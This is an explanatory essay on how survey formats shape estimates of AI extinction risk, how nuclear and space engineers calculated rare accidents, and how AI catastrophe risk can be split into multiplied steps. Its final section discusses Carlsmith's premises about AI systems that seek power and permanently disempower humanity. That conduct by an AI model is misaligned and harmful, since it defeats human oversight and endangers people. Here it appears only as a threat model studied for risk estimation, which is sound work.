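| Mean probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Share of answers at 10% or below | 10.8% | 67.7% |
| Cases judged dangerous | 37.0% | 30.5% |
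| Cases judged to need coercion | 48.6% | 40.4% |

Some of the drop in the mean may have occurred because the second scale grouped together all answers above 40%, but that grouping can't explain why answers of 10% or below became six times as common.

The two groups ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average probabilities. The median participant started calling patients dangerous at a probability of 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, but both points were about 60% of the way up the list of options. It looks as if participants had a fairly stable sense of how worrying each patient was and marked it by position on the scale, without paying much attention to the numbers. The judgements of danger did fall somewhat, so the scale had some effect on what participants thought, but far less than on the probabilities they gave.

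This is the best evidence that people express "very unlikely" on whatever scale they are given. This tendency would also explain why the estimates for AI and for all causes in the XPT survey both fell but kept nearly the same ratio.

Slovic and Monahan found the same effect among expert clinicians who assess patients for the courts. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, then sent summaries of real hospital patients to all 1,487 members of an American association of psychiatry and law, and 409 replied. Those whose scale had more small options again gave lower probabilities. Neither teaching them how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies, such as how many of a group of similar patients would harm someone, eliminated the difference.

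The frequency scales also produced lower answers overall than the probability scales, even though a given likelihood seemed more worrying to clinicians when expressed as a frequency. In a Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, the public also gave lower average answers in some cases as frequencies than as percentages, though the chances being estimated were mostly well above 1%.

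### Scales with room at the bottom

The lowest of the extra options in the psychiatric experiments was "less than 1 in 1,000". To let people express smaller chances, medical researchers designed a scale that spreads out the range from 0 to 1% logarithmically, under a drawing of a magnifying glass. They tested it on 207 people, about half of them veterans and their relatives and the rest university staff and students.

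People put their chance of having sextuplets at a median of about 1% on an ordinary line from 0 to 100%, and about 1 in 100,000 on the magnified scale. If 1% were right, sextuplets would be common, so the lower answer is clearly better. Answers about common events, such as catching a cold in the next year, did not change. This supports the idea that some of the public's 2% for AI arises because the ordinary scale has too little room for small answers, and that a better scale would let people report smaller numbers they already had in mind.

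The 1-in-X format did poorly on the same test. The researchers asked about six events and repeated the questions two weeks later. The 1-in-X answers agreed less well with people's own rankings of the events than answers on the magnified scale and two ordinary ones, and they were less consistent between sessions. People also had more trouble using the format. One likely reason is that a larger X means a smaller chance, so a respondent who wants to raise an estimate has to lower the number. People have trouble converting very small proportions between formats even when they are given the proportion and don't have to estimate it. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had participants convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found systematic errors.

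Readers also tend to see a risk as larger in the 1-in-X format. Savadori and Pighin (2025) found this in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, which compared figures such as "1 in 50" and "20 in 1000". If "1 in 1,000" feels like a lot, a respondent who wants to convey a tiny chance has to choose a bigger X. That would lower the probabilities people give, though probably not by a factor of several hundred thousand.

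Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, came closest to separating the effects of the two changes that the XPT survey made together. In three experiments, people estimated the chances of various hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a list of comparison risks. The choice of scale strongly affected the answers, and the comparison risks did not reduce this effect. But the comparison risks did tend to lower gross overestimates of rare events, and they changed estimates of more common events less. So both the unit and the examples probably contributed to the fall in the XPT survey, and adding examples to a survey won't remove the effect of its unit.

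Ordinary percentage scales have a different problem, which is that some people write 50% to mean that they don't know. Windschitl (2003), in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood*, discusses this kind of unintended use of the 0–100% scale. These answers can greatly raise the mean when the other answers are tiny. If 90 people say 1 in 30 million and ten who don't know say 50%, the mean is 5%. The median is still 1 in 30 million, which is one reason to prefer it here, but such answers can shift the median too. If a fifth of the sample writes 50% out of ignorance and everyone else answers below that, the median of the whole group is the 62.5th percentile of the other answers.

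### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could measure how much of the fall came from the unit by randomly assigning people to four groups, which would answer either in percentages or in 1-in-X form, with or without examples. The examples would use the same unit as the answer, so lightning would appear as 0.0003% in one group and 1 in 300,000 in another. Each person would answer only once, so having seen the question before couldn't affect the answer. This design would divide the total fall for AI, about 5.8 orders of magnitude, into a part due to the unit, a part due to the examples, and a part that appears only when the two are combined.

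The four groups would not reveal why people changed their answers. For that, researchers would also have to vary the list, with some people seeing examples that stop at 1 in 1,000 and others seeing examples that continue to 1 in 10 billion. Everyone would rank a set of dangers from most to least likely, and estimate some events whose frequencies are known. The explanations then predict different results:

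| Explanation | AI estimate when the list is longer | Estimates of known events |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Falls for most people, whatever they think of AI | Common and rare events both shift towards the numbers shown |
| People express "very unlikely" on any scale | Falls mainly for people who rank AI near the bottom | Rare events shift with the list, common ones hardly move |
| Comparison corrects the number | Stays about the same | Rare events get closer to their true frequency under either list |

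The existing evidence fits a mixture of explanations. Persoskie and Downs's comparison risks mostly affected rare events, which simple anchoring would not predict. The people who kept choosing the lowest number can't have successfully corrected a mistake. The psychiatric experiments closely match the XPT pattern, so the most likely explanation is that most of the fall came from people who meant "very unlikely" both times, and some came from people who corrected answers that had badly overstated what they believed.

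If that is right, the public's answers of 2% and 1 in 30 million carry nearly the same information, and neither should be used to calculate expected losses.

### Boxes, sliders and buttons

Smaller changes also affect answers about AI. In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans on how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the poll casual and its results rough. People answered by typing in a text box, moving a slider or choosing a button marked with a range. Across all formats, the mean was 24% and the median 11%.

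Respondents who got buttons gave substantially lower answers. Grace and Young think this is because two of the buttons read "<1%" and "1–5%", which made low probabilities more noticeable and more acceptable to choose. Participants in the psychiatric experiments also gave lower answers when they were offered smaller probabilities to choose from.

The poll also asked for the probability again after people read an argument about AI risk. Those with a slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace suggests they may just have been unable to select the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for persuasiveness and then cut their probability from 26% to 0%. Some apparent changes of mind in such polls are probably noise, so a small difference between two formats is weak evidence unless the sample is large.

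A survey of a Harvard audience in March 2026 distinguished much less finely between small probabilities. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave people seven ranges, the lowest of which was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Someone who thought the chance was 4% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in a billion, and the analysis counted both as 2.5%.

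The median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% after it. People with no firm view might be expected to choose 40–60%, the middle of the seven options. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk by Soares based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Both facts probably affected the answers more than the ranges did. Kestin and Soares list the answer format as one of several reasons why their figures are much higher than those of AI researchers, whose median was 5% when they could type any number.

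### Did the researchers mean 5%?

The researchers' 5% comes from the 2023 survey that AI Impacts ran with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey tested its own wording by randomly giving respondents one of three versions of the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets them out, and all three asked about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

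| What causes it | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | Within 100 years | 5% |

All respondents also got a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", which had a median of 5% too.

AI Impacts takes the similarity of these medians as a sign that the result is robust, but they are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together, yet its median was twice as high. Mentioning a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. A factor of two is small next to 600,000, but every version asked for a probability in the same way and none provided examples. The comparison therefore tests the effect of wording, not the effect of the unit.

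Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a minuscule number. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may represent tiny fractions of a percent, but this hardly affects the median or the mean.

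These points are convincing against rounding but weaker against the effect that Slovic and Monahan found, since the students whose answers averaged 44% weren't rounding up from 12%. The whole distribution moved when the scale changed, including the high answers, so the scale could have had an effect even if many answers were above 5%.

Grace's better argument is that researchers who had spent a lot of time on the social effects of very advanced AI gave answers similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of the others. If seeing a few rare events were enough to correct an overestimate, these researchers should have come across such comparisons and lowered their numbers. People who are already worried are more likely to spend time on the subject, which could hide a reduction, but a fall of several orders of magnitude would be hard to hide. Grace also notes that the XPT result has been seen only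 once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some tell respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, adds that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

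Assuming that such machines will exist does raise the answer for anyone who doubts they will. If someone gives them a 50% chance of ever being built and thinks only they could cause extinction, a 10% probability of extinction conditional on their being built is 5% overall. But the three extinction questions in the table contain no such assumption. Dietterich's broader point is harder to dismiss, because asking for the probability of extinction suggests that the possibility is worth estimating. All four versions mention extinction, so comparing them can't measure the effect of mentioning it.

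Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's doubt that respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts itself advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. The difference between a median of 5% and 10% matters little in a rough estimate, but it would matter a great deal if another question format produced a median of one in a million.

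### Experts and superforecasters

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet given superforecasters or domain experts the 1-in-X question with examples, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment to compare ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. After a few hundred participants, some methods seemed to give more accurate answers than others for low probabilities, but Karger did not know whether this difference would persist.

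The unit probably affects superforecasters and experts much less than it affects the public. XPT participants had months to revise their answers, and the superforecasters gave a median of 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030 even though they were answering in percentages. An expert who gives about 0.004% for asteroids and similar natural dangers and 3% for AI is unlikely to mean one in a million for AI.

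The unit could affect the answer, since a change of scale affected clinicians who assess violent patients for a living. Even a modest effect could matter. If a different format lowered the AI experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3% and left the superforecasters' at 0.38%, the experts would become the less worried group.

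## What did nuclear and space engineers learn from estimating rare accidents?

Engineers can calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of the parts that would have to fail first, instead of asking people to estimate it. The nuclear industry and NASA have done this for decades, and some researchers now want to do the same for AI. Enough reactors and spacecraft have failed that some of the engineers' results can be checked.

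### Calculating an accident from its parts

Engineers estimate the risk of rare accidents using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences?

The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a power cut. An event tree then branches at each safeguard that should respond, with one branch for success and one for failure, so that every path through the tree describes a possible accident or near miss. To estimate how often a safeguard fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which breaks the failure down into combinations of smaller ones, such as a pump that won't start while its backup is under repair. The analyst takes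 the probabilities of these smaller failures from operating records where they exist, and otherwise relies on expert judgement, as with breaks in large pipes.

Engineers multiply the numbers along a path to get the frequency of that accident. They then add the frequencies of all paths that end with badly damaged fuel to get the core damage frequency, which they state per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

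Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid once every 20 years on average. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 1,000. If both fail, the operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, both fail 1 time in a million. This sequence of failures would then damage the core 0.05 × 0.000001 × 0.1 times a year, or once in 200 million years.

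Now suppose that a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel. Both then fail about 1 time in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001), and core damage by this path happens once in 2 million years, a hundred times as often. A third generator of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, all three would fail together 1 time in a billion, but a shared cause would still disable all three about 1 time in 10,000.

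Such a common-cause failure happened at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. Either of two circuit breakers should have been able to shut down the reactor automatically, but neither opened. An operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. The same thing happened again within days, and both times the latches in the two breakers had jammed in the same way, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024).

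Because the inputs are uncertain, a good PRA gives a range as well as a single figure. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million per year and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. If the frequency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is 1 in 37,000, because the highest values pull the mean up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines. These ranges typically cover uncertainty about the inputs, but they leave out the chance that the model is wrong and any accident that the analysts did not include.

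### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, a study for Congress estimated that a reactor accident in which every safeguard failed could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government body that promoted nuclear power, polled experts and estimated the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

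By the early 1970s, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees, and the commission saw a chance to replace the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that put three years and 70 person-years into the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear power plants.

The team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. Most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. The team put the probability of an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million a year across all 100 reactors, and noted in its summary that a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre. It also put a person's yearly chance of dying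 in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning.

These comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident, so they left out cancers that would appear decades later. The summary's charts also implied that the accident probabilities were right to within a factor of five. Operating experience was too limited to support such precision. The NRC noted that American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. But even if the true rate had been 1 in 200 per reactor-year, a hundred times the estimate, there would have been a 37% chance of seeing no melt in that time.

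Strong criticism of the study led the NRC to appoint a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method and called the study a substantial advance. It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed sparse data, questionable statistics and the study team's inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that the summary described the report poorly and made reactors look safer, compared with other dangers, than the analysis justified.

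In a January 1979 policy statement, the NRC accepted these findings and withdrew its endorsement of the summary. It no longer regarded the study's overall risk estimate as reliable, though it still supported wider use of PRA. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that the decision nonetheless had a chilling effect on the agency's staff.

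Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had named small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Most engineers had worried more about a large pipe suddenly breaking, which plants were designed to survive. The accident also fit the study's expectation that most meltdowns would do little harm off site. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 released about two million times as much radioactive iodine.

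The study's probability is harder to judge. By March 1979, American reactors had run for perhaps 400 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 2% chance of a core melt by then. One accident suggests that the estimated rate was too low but doesn't disprove it.

Using the NRC's more recent figures, Siu and colleagues also arrive at an average of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year for American plants, but they call the similarity to WASH-1400's estimate largely coincidental. The newer estimates include fires and earthquakes, for which WASH-1400 gave no core damage frequencies. Including them would have raised WASH-1400's total. The newer total is as low as it is partly because owners have since improved their plants.

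### The Space Shuttle

Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe early NASA risk calculations so pessimistic that they gave a mission only a small probability of success. NASA began to use probabilistic risk assessment much more after the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials regularly put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 flights, as The New York Times (2005) reported. At that rate, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in 274 years of daily launches. NASA's engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident and made the disagreement famous, wrote that NASA exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

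Evidence against the officials' figure of 1 in 100,000 was available before Challenger flew. Solid-fuel rockets, the kind that failed on Challenger, had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures were on the first flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 may be fairer for a mature rocket. To justify 1 in 100,000, someone would still have had to show why the shuttle's boosters were 2,000 times as reliable as other mature solid-fuel rockets.

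The shuttle flew 135 times and was lost twice, the second time when Columbia broke up on its return in 2003. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the officials had been right, and 39% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The first loss, on the 25th flight, had already discredited the officials' figure, which implied only a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss by then.

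The engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights as well. Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used the latest PRA and the lessons of 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes their method. According to a collectSPACE news report, the analysts estimated a 1 in 9 chance of losing the crew on each of the first nine flights and a 1 in 10 chance on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight.

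Those rates imply an expected 2.6 losses in 25 flights, but only one occurred. The chance of one loss or none would have been about 25%, so the record is compatible with the new figures, though a rate of 1 in 25 fits it at least as well. The analysts also knew by then which parts had failed. PRAs done a dozen years after the first launch, well after Challenger, still gave probabilities several times lower than the retrospective ones.

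Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, find that new rockets generally fail more often on early flights than PRAs predict. They explain that a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, after testing and flights have exposed most of the design errors. An analyst can't list an error that nobody has discovered yet, so the calculation is most misleading when a system is new. This was one reason NASA kept revising its model. After the Columbia accident, NASA introduced inspection and repair in orbit and the option of rescuing the crew, and Teri Hamlin and other NASA analysts added these to the model.

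### How often have reactor cores been damaged?

Nuclear reactors have now run long enough to compare the calculated rates with a count of accidents. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked three reactors at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, Ramana (2011), in *Beyond our imagination*, argued that severe accidents had occurred much more often than risk models predicted. The size of the gap depends on what one counts. All but one of the observed rates below come from Siu and colleagues, and the row with ten accidents comes from Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

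| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid, early ones included | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Core melts, with Fukushima as one | 10 | 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Clearer cases only, with Fukushima as three | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one each | 3 | about 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
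| American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |
| Average of recent American PRAs | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |

Every observed rate is 4 to 15 times the calculated one. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence under any reasonable assumption about how safety has varied over time and between regions.

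Siu and colleagues object that a simple count treats all reactors as interchangeable. Chernobyl's design was very different from any American power plant's, owners have made many changes to their plants since 1979, and the calculated frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten even among American plants. A regulator can't use a count that mixes these plants to determine whether a particular one is safe today. Siu and colleagues concede that analysts should re-examine their methods if the count and the calculations differ greatly.

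The American record alone can't establish whether the rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year is right. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is about 17%, so Three Mile Island is only mildly surprising. The world record is much harder to reconcile with that rate, which implies 0.77 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years and a chance of roughly 1 in 7,000 of six or more.

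That last calculation assumes that the six accidents were independent, but the three at Fukushima shared a site-wide cause: one tsunami cut off cooling to all three reactors. An estimate of the average rate per reactor should still count the three melts separately, but a test of how strongly the record contradicts a PRA should count them once, because they are a single piece of evidence. Counting Fukushima once leaves four accidents on the list, and the chance of four or more is about 1 in 125.

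That is still strong evidence that the world's reactors, over their whole history, have been more dangerous than American reactors are now, according to American PRAs. Both sides could accept this, but they disagree about how much of the difference comes from better plants and how much from optimistic models. A count of accidents can't separate the two. Owners have often corrected the faults behind past accidents, so the old rate probably overstates today's risk. But each major accident revealed something that earlier analyses had missed or underrated, and there is no reason to think Fukushima was the last to do so.

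For the newest reactor designs, owners and manufacturers calculate accident rates from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million per reactor-year. As with the forecasters' one-in-a-million estimates, confirming a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million accident-free reactor-years. The 449 reactors operating at the end of 2021 would take more than 6,000 years to accumulate that many.

### Learning from near misses

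Near misses provide evidence much faster than accidents do. If core damage requires a power cut, two failed generators and a failed repair, a plant will have many power cuts and an occasional generator failure long before all four happen together. The NRC calls such events accident precursors. The Lewis group recommended studying them, and the agency started a programme to do so in 1979, soon after Three Mile Island.

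Analysts read the reports that plants must file after a malfunction and screen out the minor ones, dropping 141 of 165 at the first screening in 2024. They enter each remaining event into a PRA model of the plant, which treats whatever failed as failed and keeps the usual failure probabilities for the other safeguards. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was faulty but never needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

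In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC's analysts later put the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse event, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The worst near miss on the NRC's list happened in March 1978 at Rancho Seco in California, where a failed power supply cut off the main cooling water to the steam generators. The failure also gave the operators false readings, so they were slow to turn on the backup. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 3 in 10.

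These probabilities can also test a PRA's total. If the PRA is right, the chances of core damage from a year's near misses should add up to roughly the number of accidents it predicts for that year. The probabilities for the seven significant precursors on the NRC's list for 1978 add up to 0.34. Between 50 and 100 American reactors were operating, so the rate for that year was between 1 in 150 and 1 in 300 per reactor, about a hundred times WASH-1400's estimate.

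The test is rough, since 1978 was an unusually bad year and Rancho Seco accounts for almost 90% of the sum. Without Rancho Seco, the rate would still have been around ten times the estimate. Comments on the first precursor study, published by the NRC, advise caution in comparing its results with a PRA. The study used generic failure rates that did not represent any particular plant. Plants also fix what went wrong, so past probabilities may not apply to the future. A precursor analysis also takes its remaining probabilities from a PRA. If the PRA omits a cause that would disable the last two safeguards together, the near miss will look safer than it was. The NRC therefore describes the programme as a "partial check" on the main accidents that PRAs predict.

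Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors, or near misses, from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and one more event like Rancho Seco would add more risk than all 74 combined. Because a few events account for most of the risk, a fall in the number of precursors is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

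In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) recommend using precursors, or near misses, alongside probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) because they consider PRA weakest at estimating absolute overall risk. AI developers could in principle keep similar records of near misses, but the method also needs a model of how a near miss would have become a catastrophe. Nobody has a model for AI that has been tested as PRA has.

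### What practitioners trust

Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) acknowledge that it omits some accidents. Siu and colleagues write that an accident may be missing because analysts judged it unimportant or because nobody knew about it. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. They concentrated on reactors at full power until a French study around 1990 showed that reactors can be about as dangerous when shut down or running at low power. Published accident frequencies still typically exclude sabotage and the effects of ageing. Nearly all of these omissions make the estimated total frequency too low, since adding another way for the core to melt can only raise it.

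Errors in the parts a model does include are less one-sided. Early analysts had to guess how often many initiating events occur, and later statistics showed that they had guessed too high. The NRC found that PRA values for individual components such as pumps generally agreed with operating records. Failure rates for single components have therefore proved more accurate than assumptions about how failures combine.

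Human action is among the hardest things to model because people both cause accidents and stop them. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse reactor lost the main supply of cooling water to its steam generators, and an operator's mistake then cut off the emergency supply. Other staff went to the equipment and restored the emergency supply by hand. The NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100, a figure that depends heavily on how likely they thought staff were to restore the water.

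People also decide what to use an estimate for. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe. Wellock thinks probabilistic risk assessment became more useful once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission no longer needed it for that purpose and could use it to find weaknesses. NASA officials also had a programme to defend. When reading a very low estimate, it helps to ask whether the organisation that produced it would have published a high one.

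Many practitioners trust a PRA's ranking of dangers more than its estimate of the total risk. Some go further and say that the numbers are meaningless and only the insights matter. Siu and colleagues reject this view because a regulator needs numbers to compare the risk of a fire with that of a flood. They put more trust in the estimated change in core damage frequency from a modification than in the frequency itself, because many of the same errors affect the estimates before and after the modification and cancel out.

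Suppose engineers use a model to estimate that a new generator would cut a plant's core damage frequency from 5 to 2 per million years. The model omits floods, which add another 10 per million years and which the generator would not affect, so the true frequency would fall from 15 to 12. The estimated reduction of 3 per million years is still correct, and it may be all the owner needs to decide whether to buy the generator. But the estimated total is too low by a factor of three before the purchase and six after it, and the model's ranking of the plant's dangers omits the largest one.

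## Can an AI risk be calculated by splitting it into steps?

Researchers can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to it, judging the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying. For three steps A, B and C, the probability that all of them happen is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Researchers have to judge these probabilities because nobody has failure records for the steps like those engineers have for pumps and generators.

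Splitting a risk into steps is attractive for very small probabilities because nobody has to judge one directly. Six steps with a 10% chance each give a risk of one in a million. But errors multiply too. If each step really has a 20% chance, the risk is 1 in 15,625, which is 64 times as high.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

A well-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems seeking power for themselves cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. These systems would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

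Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment to ask superforecasters about the same premises. The superforecasters answered alone, then discussed the questions as a team and updated their answers in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
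| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

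Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can double the total. For example, 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations seemed most important that day.

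Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters' overall probability that all six premises are true was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of this gap may come from multiplying medians. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. To find a group's view of the overall probability, it is therefore better to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

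The superforecasters may also have thought the total risk was higher than the product of their estimates for each step. The survey asked them whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from estimating the total directly, because critics had warned that multiplying tends to underestimate the risk.

### Why the product can be too low

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can give too low an answer, partly because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Someone who judged each step separately would give it a probability of 50%, and multiplying would give 12.5%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%. Someone who took the earlier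 steps into account would say 50% for the first, 82% for the second and 89% for the third, because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control.

This is the mistake of treating two diesel generators as independent when they share contaminated fuel. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related objection to models in which catastrophe happens only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no evidence either way should give catastrophe a higher probability than they might at first.

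People are also reluctant to say that anything is almost certain. If an outcome requires ten steps and each has a 99% chance, the outcome has about a 90% chance. Someone who never goes above 90% for a step would give the outcome at most about a 35% chance. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this name to the practice of listing many stages, assigning a probability to each and multiplying them to get a small final answer.

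Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and put Trump's overall chance at 2%, an average of about 52% per stage. Prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance by late March 2016, and he went on to win. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* interprets that 75% as roughly an 80% chance of getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident without the market price.

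One surprising nomination is weak evidence against the method, particularly since Yudkowsky chose the example after the result was known. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, points out that Yudkowsky gives only two examples of failure. One is Kaufman's own estimate about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman thinks going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go too smoothly. Businesses often use the same method to predict how many potential customers will complete every stage of a sale, and Kaufman says these estimates are pretty accurate. But a business can usually count how many people drop out at each stage, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes.

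To check whether the number of premises had affected the result, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three. Their probabilities were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions agree, so the match is reassurance that the estimates are consistent, but not that 5% is correct. Carlsmith also notes that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true.

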